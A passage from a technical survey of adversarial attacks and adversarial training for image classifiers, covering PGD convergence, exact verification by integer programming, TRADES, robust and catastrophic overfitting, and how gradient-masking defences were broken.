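where Π is the projection and the step size αₖ may change from step to step. Cevher points out that researchers on adversarial examples use the name of this method incorrectly, since in practice they prefer repeated FGSM steps.

Tao and colleagues worked out how sign steps relate to textbook gradient steps. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so a sign step is a gradient step in which each entry has its own step size, α divided by the absolute slope of that entry. Near a maximum the slopes shrink and these step sizes grow to compensate, so the search keeps moving by α and can step back and forth across the peak without settling. The loss 6a − a² from the previous section has its maximum of 9 at a = 3. From a = 0, sign steps of size 2 go to 2, then 4, then 2 again, and the loss stays at 8 indefinitely, even though it has only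 one peak. Textbook steps with α = 0.1 go to 0.6, 1.08, 1.46 and so on, approaching 3.

The same thing can happen in the two-variable example. From (0.2, 0.12), PGD with α = 0.1 moves to (0.3, 0.22) and then back, so the loss alternates between 0.25 and 0.21.

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm multiplies the sign of the gradient by the gradient's ℓ1 norm, so its steps also shrink as the gradient approaches zero. PGD drops this factor and uses a constant step size α.

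As a remedy, Tao and colleagues replace the sign with AdaGrad, an older optimisation method. AdaGrad divides each entry's slope by the root mean square of that entry's slopes so far, and divides the step size by the square root of the step number. On the loss 6a − a², with the same initial step of 2, AdaGrad moves to 2, 2.63 and 2.86, then approaches 3. They also built a version with momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into the direction of each step, and proved that this version converges if the loss is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere in the box. The losses of deep networks are generally not concave, as the landscape experiments below illustrate.

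In their ImageNet experiment, AdaGrad fooled the attacked network on 99.8% of the images, compared with 98.7% for PGD and 99.6% for PGD without the random start. When they fed the same images to a different network, DenseNet-121, AdaGrad's success rate was 28.4% and PGD's was 20.6%, but on several other networks the two rates differed by less than one percentage point. The convergence problem seems to have lowered PGD's success rate only slightly against the network whose gradients it used.

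The sign step also makes the step size easier to choose, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for using it. When a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct logit is −0.0001. At a probability of 0.5, the slope is −0.5, which is 5,000 times as steep. Without the sign, a step size that suits one image could therefore be useless for another. With it, α = 2/255 moves a colour value by two levels in any image.

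### A hundred thousand starting points

The two-variable loss has two maxima of very different heights. If the losses of real networks were like that, the result of PGD would depend heavily on luck. Mądry and colleagues investigated whether they are, using ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Madry et al. ran PGD from 20 random points around the same image and recorded the loss at every step. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps, and the runs reached similar values. In a larger experiment, they took five images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and ran each one until its loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower for the networks trained on PGD examples.

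The runs didn't all reach the same perturbation. The distances between the maxima were close to those between random points in the box, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, two random points in the box are about 1.4 apart in the ℓ2 norm, and the longest diagonal is about 3.5. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss was lower in the middle than at the ends but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, as the corner (0.3, −0.3) does in the two-variable example.

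Because the many maxima have such similar heights, the loss depends little on which one a run finds. But on an image where the typical maximum lies close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher one may cause the network to misclassify the image, which is consistent with the extra images that 20 restarts broke on MNIST. Five images per dataset are also a small sample for conclusions about all images and networks.

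### The universality conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that it uses gradients but no information about curvature. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack, including future ones.

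Cryptography tries to stop attackers who can only run reasonably fast algorithms, not those with unlimited computing power. Madry et al. considered limiting attackers to first-order methods a natural counterpart in machine learning, where nearly all optimisation uses such methods.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist, and the conjecture does not rule them out. If 100,000 random starts all miss such a maximum, one can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.003% of starting points lead to it. This limits how easily PGD can find the maximum, but does not limit the loss there. An attacker using a different kind of search might still reach it.

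The conjecture also concerns the loss, and a higher loss doesn't always mean an error. Cevher gives a four-class example with a picture of a dog. One perturbation gives the dog a probability of 0.49 and the cat 0.51, so the network is wrong, with a loss of 0.71. Another gives the dog 0.26 and the other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network is right, with a loss of 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would prefer the second perturbation. To avoid this, the attacker can search once for each wrong label, maximising that label's logit minus the correct label's logit, and keep the best result.

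### What a flat loss curve means

A loss that has stopped rising does not necessarily mean that the attack has done all it can. Durgule examined how the loss changes during the attack on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing, using a network with two convolutional layers. Durgule trained one copy of the network normally and two on a mixture of clean and PGD images, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. For each copy, Durgule recorded the loss and the gradients at each of 20 steps for 3,000 correctly classified images, starting from one random point per image. The mean loss rose and then levelled off before the last step, as in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

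The attack needs to recompute the gradient because its direction can change greatly after one small step. Durgule measured the cosine similarity of successive gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 but only 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2.

Durgule's main claim is that loss curves indicate little about robustness. The two adversarially trained networks had similar mean losses at the end of the attack, 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. This comparison doesn't support the claim, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were about as similar as the losses, at 72.98% and 75.26%.

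A flat loss curve shows that one search has stopped, but not how close it came to the true maximum. In the two-variable example, the run that ended at (0.3, −0.3) would also produce a flat curve, at a loss of 0.42, even though a loss of 1.02 was available elsewhere. Measuring the gap requires a method that is certain to find the maximum.

### Checking PGD against exact answers

Such methods exist for small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the attacker's problem into a set of linear constraints, some of whose variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers can handle problems of this type. The networks consist of linear operations and ReLU units, which output the larger of their input z and zero. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number h, a unit's output r must satisfy

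r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ h·a and r ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces r = z, and setting a = 0 forces r = 0, so the constraints reproduce the unit exactly. The solver then either finds a perturbation in the box that changes the label or proves that there is none.

In the worst case, the solver must try every combination of zeros and ones, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that the hardness described in the first section applies to attacks on ReLU networks. These networks can compute any logical formula, so a fast attack that never failed would also solve the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem. Tjeng and colleagues kept the search manageable by first working out which units could change between zero and positive output within the box. In one MNIST network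 with 4,804 units, only about 121 could do so for a typical image at ε = 0.1, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. Tjeng and colleagues could therefore process the whole MNIST test set, while an earlier exact check, *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), had covered only ten images, with a different attack.

The table compares the error rates that PGD found with the exact ones. The four convolutional networks were trained to minimize a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, each for the ε shown, and the fully connected network was trained on PGD examples. An image is breakable if the network labels it correctly when unaltered but mislabels it under some allowed perturbation. The last column, calculated from the other three error rates, gives the share of breakable images that PGD missed.

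| MNIST network | ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Breakable images missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

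PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point at ε = 0.1, but by almost ten points at ε = 0.4, where it missed more than two fifths of the images that had an adversarial example. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, PGD found an error of 48.23%. The true error was only known to be between 49.84% and 50.20%, because the solver ran out of time on some images.

Tjeng and colleagues sorted images by the size of the smallest perturbation that would change the label, to see which ones PGD missed. PGD from a single random start almost always succeeded when this size was well below ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the size approached ε. They reason that if the smallest harmful perturbation is barely within the budget, harmful perturbations probably fill only a small part of the box, so few starting points lead to them. More restarts would presumably have found adversarial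 examples for some of the missed images. Tjeng and colleagues also noted that training a network so that many images have their nearest adversarial example just inside the budget could make it look more robust than it is.

These results don't refute the universality conjecture, because the solver doesn't rely on gradients alone. But they show that PGD can miss a substantial number of harmful perturbations even on networks of a few thousand units, so the conjecture doesn't guarantee that none remain when PGD fails to find one.

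Marro and Lombardi later obtained more favourable figures by measuring distances instead of error rates. They ran PGD, five other attacks and random noise on more than 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and kept the nearest adversarial example found for each image. They then compared its distance with that of the nearest one that exists, which they computed with Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 weights. On average, the combined attacks overestimated the distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was less than 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. They left out the 12% to 16% of cases in which the solver couldn't establish the exact distance, and these may also have been harder for the attacks.

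The two studies are compatible. If an image's nearest adversarial example lies at a distance of 0.098 and an attack finds one at 0.102, the attack overestimates the distance by only 4%, but a test at ε = 0.1 wrongly counts the image as robust. How much such errors change the robust accuracy depends on how many images have their nearest adversarial example just below ε. Neither study measures these errors on the much larger networks on which researchers normally run PGD, because exact solvers are too slow for them.

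## Training classifiers on PGD examples, 2017 to 2026

Training has to attack every image again in each epoch (one pass through the training set) because the network's weights keep changing. The attacks used in training are therefore much shorter than those used in testing, where the network is fixed and an attack can compute thousands of gradients per image.

### One training step

The method of Mądry and colleagues repeats four steps on small random groups of images, called batches.

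1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image from a new random starting point, with the weights held fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to the weights, with the perturbations held fixed.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient and discard the perturbed images.

Mądry et al. train only on perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow et al. and Kurakin et al. had mixed them with clean ones. Mądry et al. use no restarts within a batch, because each image gets a new starting point in the next epoch anyway.

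Training with seven attack steps takes seven input gradients and one weight gradient per image, while ordinary training takes only the weight gradient. An epoch on CIFAR-10 therefore takes 400,000 gradients instead of 50,000. The 40 attack steps used on MNIST bring the total to 41 gradients per image.

For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the inner maximum has an exact formula:

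max over δ of L = ln(1 + exp(−y·(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)).

With w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2), y = +1 and ε = 0.1, the clean score is 0.8. The worst perturbation, (−0.1, 0.1), lowers it to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.474. The weight gradient at the perturbed input (0.4, 0.3) is (−0.151, −0.113). A gradient descent step with step size 1 changes the weights to (2.151, −0.887) and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.440. Using the clean input's gradient with the same step size would lower it only to 0.444.

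### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so an update that protects against one perturbation might make another one worse. The previous section gave Danskin's theorem for the case of a single worst perturbation. The general form also covers ties. If φ(θ) is the inner maximum and the weights move in a direction h, then φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h·∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y),

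where δ* ranges over all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, a small enough step against its gradient must lower the worst-case loss. Other perturbations start from a lower loss, and a tiny change in the weights can't lift them above the old maximum. If several perturbations tie, the step has to lower the loss at all of them.

The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with a neural network's weights, but ReLU units have a kink at zero, and max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values, have one wherever the largest values tie. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

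The theorem also requires the true maximum, while PGD finds a local one. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies if the attacker is confined to the part of the box where this local maximum is the highest point. The update therefore makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found, but the theorem gives no assurance about the rest of the box. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a wrong point can produce an update of zero. In the loss θδ from the previous section, with θ = 0.5, the true maximum at δ = 1 gives a slope in θ of 1. An attack that stopped at δ = 0 would give a slope of 0, so the update would leave θ unchanged.

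Cevher's example showed that Mądry and colleagues were wrong about the case where several perturbations tie for the highest loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* adds that the update can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. It proposes computing several adversarial examples per image and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, combining their gradients to approximate the direction of steepest descent. For the loss θδ at θ = 0, the gradients 1 and −1 cancel, which is correct because the worst-case loss |θ| is already at its minimum.

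On CIFAR-10 this remedy raised robustness faster early in training, but only for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common rescaling of a network's internal values. Standard ReLU networks with batch normalisation did better with plain PGD training, and *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* acknowledges that current theory can't explain why. The main evidence for the ordinary update is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training.

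### How large a step the weights can take

Danskin's theorem gives a direction for updating the weights but not the size of the step, which is separate from the attack's step size α. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) studied the weights' step size for the linear classifier above, whose inner maximum is exact. They assume that a linear boundary can separate the two classes even after every allowed perturbation.

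With any constant step size, the boundary eventually turns towards the direction that leaves the widest margin around the perturbed data, and the loss on any given dataset tends to zero. But no number of steps is enough for every dataset. For any T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the step size. On the same dataset, the loss rises infinitely many times, whereas in ordinary training of this model it eventually falls at every step.

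The term ε‖w‖₁ causes the problem. Suppose an input has the value 0.01 and ε is 0.03. A positive weight wᵢ on this input adds 0.01wᵢ to the score, but the attacker can subtract 0.03wᵢ, so the best weight is zero. Updates with a fixed step size move the weight back and forth across zero. One such weight does little harm, but enough of them can outweigh the progress on useful inputs. For T = 100, the example constructed in the proof has about 1.6 billion small inputs. The proof rules out a universal guarantee, but we can infer little from it about how long training takes on ordinary images.

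Feng and Paudice also trained several kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10 and tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. In ordinary training, sharpness rises and then hovers around 2/η, where η is the step size. In adversarial training it also rose at first, but then oscillated and gradually fell. These runs used the whole training set for every update instead of the usual small random batches.

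### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack. The same architecture trained on clean digits had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but FGSM alone reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

Mądry and colleagues examined the network's weights to see how it resisted such large changes. The first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold and a scaled copy of the brightness above it, so small changes to dark pixels disappear. Thresholding suits the MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, but it is not such an easy solution for colour photographs. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on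 every test image.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) trained two versions of a residual network on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. The table gives their white-box accuracy at ε = 8/255, the perturbation limit used in training.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
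| Narrow | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy against 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by almost eight points. Both FGSM-trained networks did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, because of the label leaking described earlier, and misclassified every PGD image. Mądry and colleagues considered the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

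### Larger networks

Robust classification is harder than standard classification because the decision boundary has to avoid a whole box around each image, not just a single point. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the boxes around them, so a network needs more capacity, meaning more units and weights, to represent the more complicated boundary.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST. They started with a small network that had two convolutional layers, of two and four filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every image the same label. As size increased, the loss on PGD examples fell. On CIFAR-10, the wider network in the table recovered 7.9 points of clean accuracy but gained only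 2.1 points against 20-step PGD.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that robust accuracy still depends much more on model size and architecture than clean accuracy does. One response is adversarial distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large robust one.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

PGD training uses one loss for two aims: predicting the right label, and keeping the prediction stable under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them. Their starting point is that

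robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that are correctly classified but close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

Natural accuracy and robustness can conflict. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an error of 50%, with or without an attack. The example is artificial because an allowed perturbation can change the correct class. The usual perturbation budgets for images are meant to prevent this.

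Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each aim. With two classes, y is +1 or −1, and the classifier computes a score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class. Training then solves

minimise over θ: average of [ φ(f(x)·y) + max over δ of φ(f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ) ],

where φ is a loss that falls as its argument grows, such as the logistic loss. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second penalises any perturbation that moves the score away from the clean prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. A large λ makes the second term almost constant, so training favours accuracy, while a small λ favours stability. In the stripes example, these extremes lead to the striped classifier and the constant one.

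For more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the objective with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Without that paper's additional terms for unlabelled data, the loss for one image is

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) ),

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and β sets the weight on stability. A few PGD steps search for the δ that maximises the divergence. The search can't start from the clean image, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient vanishes.

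Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES had a robust accuracy of about 57% on a white-box test where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Much of its apparently large improvement on PGD training turned out to depend on when training stopped.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long PGD training can make a network less robust on test images, whereas long ordinary training usually improves test performance or at least doesn't harm it. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and reduced the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy under a ten-step attack jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images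 kept falling.

They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives their error rates converted to robust accuracy. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | ε | Best during training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
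| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES themselves, its robust error was 44.1% at the best point and 50.6% at the end of training. The published comparison had therefore compared an early-stopped TRADES network with a PGD network trained for too long. Rice and colleagues chose the best point using the test images, so their 43.2% and 44.1% are both slightly optimistic.

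Smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data did better, giving a more robust network at some epochs, although the results varied widely between epochs.

Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. Weight averaging keeps a running mean of the weights during training and uses it for the final network. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) kept the checkpoint from each run that performed best on separate validation images. In their comparison, weight averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9%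 on CIFAR-100.

### Free and fast training

In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" training to reduce the computation that PGD training requires. It uses each batch several times in a row, and each backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for updating both the weights and the perturbation.

In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed "fast" training, which returns to a single gradient-sign step but starts it from a random point in the box. Each image needs two gradients instead of eight. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 tests, 100 epochs took 32 minutes with fast training, 33 with free training and 116 with PGD.

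One-step training can fail partway through a run, with or without the random start, which had seemed to solve the problem that Goodfellow and Kurakin could not. Accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which accuracy declines slowly and the network keeps much of its robustness.

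### Catastrophic overfitting, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network on FGSM examples and saved its weights at short intervals. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In another run, recorded at shorter intervals, most of the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch.

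In the 200 to 300 batches before the network collapsed, the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped from 0.79 to 0.32, which was the clearest warning. It reached zero during the collapse, so the training attack no longer pointed towards harmful perturbations. The network was in effect training on clean images, and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so it did not reveal the collapse.

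Pan then compared the collapsed weights with the running average of the weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. On this account, training does not reverse the drift because the drift hardly changes the training loss.

These measurements explain convincingly why a collapsed network stays collapsed, but less well why the drift begins. Pan's argument that averaging cancels out the drift assumes that the drift has no preferred direction. Pan acknowledges that this assumption is false for plain FGSM training, the method measured here.

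Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share, and connects robust overfitting to milder forgetting of these features. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the one-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern to which a network has learned a fixed response. This resembles the label-leaking explanation from 2016. The explanations are compatible because one describes how the weights move and the others describe how that movement affects the network.

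### Can one-step training match PGD?

*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies for catastrophic overfitting by what they change. Some add randomness to the starting point, some adapt the attack step size, and others add a penalty to the loss. Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods using the same network, training schedule and data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs.

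| Training method | Main idea | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | Many steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | Many steps | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| FGSM | One step | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| Fast | Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Free | Reused batches | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | Stronger random noise | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | Penalty on diverging gradients | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
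| LIET | Less label information | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | Penalty on changed outputs | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |

FGSM's figure is as high as 37.3% only because Pan and Yao kept the best checkpoint from before any collapse. They conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. The one-step methods also used weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the second row. The best of them came within half a percentage point of that row on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time.

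A training method that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.4%, compared with 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for PGD with averaging.

A different approach keeps the weak attack and changes the loss. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits whose curvature never exceeds one half. If f(x) is the list of logits and d = f(x + δ) − f(x) is the change that the attack causes, then

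L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + d·∇fL(f(x)) + ¼‖d‖₂².

Training minimises the right-hand side. Its first term is the clean loss, and the other two penalise changes in the logits, much as the second term of TRADES penalises changes in the probabilities. The gradient ∇fL is computed directly from the class probabilities, as in the first section, so it needs no extra backpropagation.

In the first section's three-class example, the logits were 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog, with a loss of 0.14 if the picture shows a car. Suppose an attack raises the cat logit by 1 and lowers the car logit by 1. The bound is then 0.14 + 0.26 + 0.50 = 0.90, while the actual loss is 0.75. Overestimating the loss can help early in training, but the bound becomes too pessimistic later. You and Lee therefore also propose a version that shifts gradually from the bound to the ordinary adversarial loss.

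They report that the new loss made several existing methods more robust, and their measurements suggest that it does so by smoothing the loss around each image. However, the inequality holds only for the perturbation that the attack found, so it does not bound the loss at perturbations that a single step missed.

Pan instead lets the drift happen and then undoes it. After each epoch, a guard measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. The underlying one-step method, which penalises differences between clean and attacked logits, collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the guard and in none of four with it. Mean AutoAttack accuracy with the guard was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD with averaging. A run took about 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD.

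Final accuracy depends heavily on when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.6% accuracy. With a threshold of 10, the guard acted one epoch later, after the average itself had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. The guard also fails with plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

On CIFAR-100 the same approach reached 27.15%, slightly more than PGD with averaging, but the guard never acted, so the result came from the underlying method. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence of reliability, since by Pan's calculation the collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. In one collapsed run of the underlying method, validation accuracy under PGD stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the guard would not have acted.

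## When PGD overstated robustness, 2018 to 2026

The networks that collapsed in Pan's experiments looked highly robust under three-step PGD but had almost no robustness under ten steps. Many published defences also looked robust because PGD failed to find harmful perturbations that existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, so a defender must show that none can succeed.

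Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly while staying within the perturbation limits the inventors had chosen. The table gives the accuracy that remained when each defence was used alone.

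| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects images at unusual distances from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
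| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from a generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds attacks computed on an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The budgets differ, so the rows are not directly comparable. Cascade training was tested at ε = 0.015, about half the budget used for PGD training. These two defences were the only ones without masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below the published figure. Adding PixelDefend to PGD training gave no extra robustness.

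### Restoring a usable gradient

Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the loss is three times the rounded value. At 0.63 the loss is 1.8, and a tiny change to the pixel leaves it at 1.8. The gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. Athalye and colleagues run the defence unchanged to compute its output, but ignore the rounding when they compute the gradient. The gradient is then 3, so the attacker raises the pixel. At 0.66 it rounds to 0.7, and the loss rises to 2.1.

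Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) repairs the attacker's gradient. Where a step in the defence changes the image too much to ignore, the attacker substitutes a similar smooth function, but only in the gradient computation. Using the substitute to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker or useless, depending on the defence.

Thermometer encoding needed this repair because its output changes only when the input crosses a threshold. With ten levels, for example, it turns 0.66 into 1111110000, which stays the same until the value reaches the next threshold. The paper that introduced the encoding had reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combining it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of PGD training without the encoding.

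PGD needs a different fix against defences that randomise the network. Suppose raising a pixel's value changes the loss at a rate of +3 in 40% of the network's random settings and −1 in the other 60%. The average rate is +0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a gradient computed from one setting has the wrong sign 60% of the time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many settings, a method called expectation over transformation. Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing as a defence, had dismissed an attack over many settings as "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest test. Averaging the gradient reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

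A third group of defences passes the image through a network many times before classifying it. Backpropagating through such a long computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. An attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the preprocessing would leave unchanged, which removes the preprocessing from the gradient computation. BPDA alone reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

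### Warning signs

Several results suggest gradient masking. A single-step attack may lower accuracy more than PGD, or a gradient-free attack may lower it more than a gradient-based one. Random perturbations may succeed where PGD fails. Accuracy may barely fall as ε grows, or stay above zero when perturbation size is unlimited. Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not cover every case.

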